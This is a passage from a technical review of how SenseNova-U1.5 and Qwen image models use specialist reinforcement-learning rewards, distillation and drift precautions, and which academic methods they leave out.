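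*SenseNova-U1.5* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 8 billion parameters for generating images and about as many for understanding them. The model generates images by flow matching directly on pixels rather than in a latent space. The team first trains it for 465,000 steps on generation, then for 80,000 on a mixture of understanding and generation, and then for 10,500 of supervised fine-tuning. They then train four specialists and distil them into one model in 800 steps, using 25,600 samples for each specialist.

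| Specialist | Data for this stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | About 280,000 prompts, alternating with text prompts | HPSv3++ or the text check, depending on the prompt |
| Text | About 60,000 prompts in English and Chinese | Text check |
| Infographics | The same kinds of prompt, and about 120,000 preference pairs | Text check, then DPO on the pairs, then the text check and HPSv3++ in turn |
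| Editing | About 120,000 examples | The lowest of four or five scores from a vision-language model |

HPSv3++ is a successor to HPSv3 whose training allows for the generator changing as it improves. The text check counts how often each word appears in the request (g_w) and in the software's transcript of the image (o_w):

r = Σ_w min(g_w, o_w) / Σ_w max(g_w, o_w)

For Chinese it counts characters instead. If the request is "OPEN ALL DAY ALL NIGHT" and the transcript reads "OPEN ALL DAY NIGHT NIGHT", the reward is 4/6, or 0.67. The check ignores word order because text-reading software often scrambles it in crowded layouts, so an image reading "MAN BITES DOG" gets the full reward when the request was "DOG BITES MAN". The check is also stricter about spelling than the edit-based reward described earlier. A sign reading "BAKRY" instead of "BAKERY" gets 0 rather than 0.83.

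Diao and colleagues warn that training on visual preference alone can make lettering less legible. They therefore alternate between text-rendering prompts and aesthetic prompts, giving each image only one reward. The scores don't need a common scale, but no single image has to be both attractive and correctly spelt. A picture with ugly but accurate lettering gets full marks in a text round, and the aesthetic rounds have to correct the ugliness. For editing, the reward is the lowest score, so good work on one aspect can't offset a failure on another. An edit with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2.

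The team also took several precautions against drift. They used KL weights of 0.01 or 0.02, and they froze the last generation block and the output layer for the aesthetic and text specialists. These two specialists train on five consecutive steps chosen from the first ten of 30. The text specialist uses GRPO-Guard's corrected clipping, and the aesthetic specialist uses the Flow-CPS sampler to avoid leftover noise. Diao and colleagues report no runs without these precautions, so it is unclear which ones matter.

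They also give no scores from before and after reinforcement learning, and no human comparison. SenseNova-U1.5 beats its predecessor on most image benchmarks, but it also has a new decoder and about 59 million additional training images. On one benchmark, OneIG, the diversity score fell slightly, from 0.166 to 0.159 for English prompts and from 0.176 to 0.165 for Chinese ones, and any of the changes could have caused the drop.

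The effect of rewriting the prompts, by contrast, has been measured. It raised the model's Qwen-Image-Bench score on Chinese prompts from 52.43 to 60.13, almost three times the gain that Qwen-Image-2.0 got from reinforcement learning and distillation together. The models differ, but a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing whether a rewriter was used. The same table also lists Qwen's six final scores, identical to the second decimal, under the name Qwen-Image2-Pro. Diao and colleagues apparently copied them, so they aren't an independent check.

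### Shared practices and missing methods

Both teams train specialist models and merge them by on-policy distillation. They discard prompts whose images all score about the same, and they focus training on the noisy early steps. DanceGRPO did better when it trained on all the steps, so these developers seem willing to give up some reward for stability. SenseNova's infographic specialist also uses guidance the way Qwen does.

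SenseNova's use of GRPO-Guard and Flow-CPS shows that some academic refinements reach released models quickly, but others are missing from both developers' accounts. In their survey, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO, many of which present ways to estimate what each denoising step contributed. TreeGRPO, for example, compares images that branch from the same latent, and reportedly trains 2.4 times as fast. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step, so that differences in reward must come from that step. Neither developer describes using branches, separate rewards for each step, a reward for variety, or DDRL's penalty based on training data.

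Reward gradients are also missing, and Qwen's set-up suggests a practical reason. Its scorers run on remote servers and return only a number, not a gradient. A background process collects the scores so that image generation can continue in the meantime.

Methods that developers don't report using may still work. Developers may have tried them without reporting it, or may not have had time to try them. Xu and colleagues point out that researchers have tested reinforcement learning for diffusion models mainly with low-rank corrections, whereas a company may retrain every weight on many rewards at once. A method that speeds up training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a single reward still needs to be tested under those conditions.
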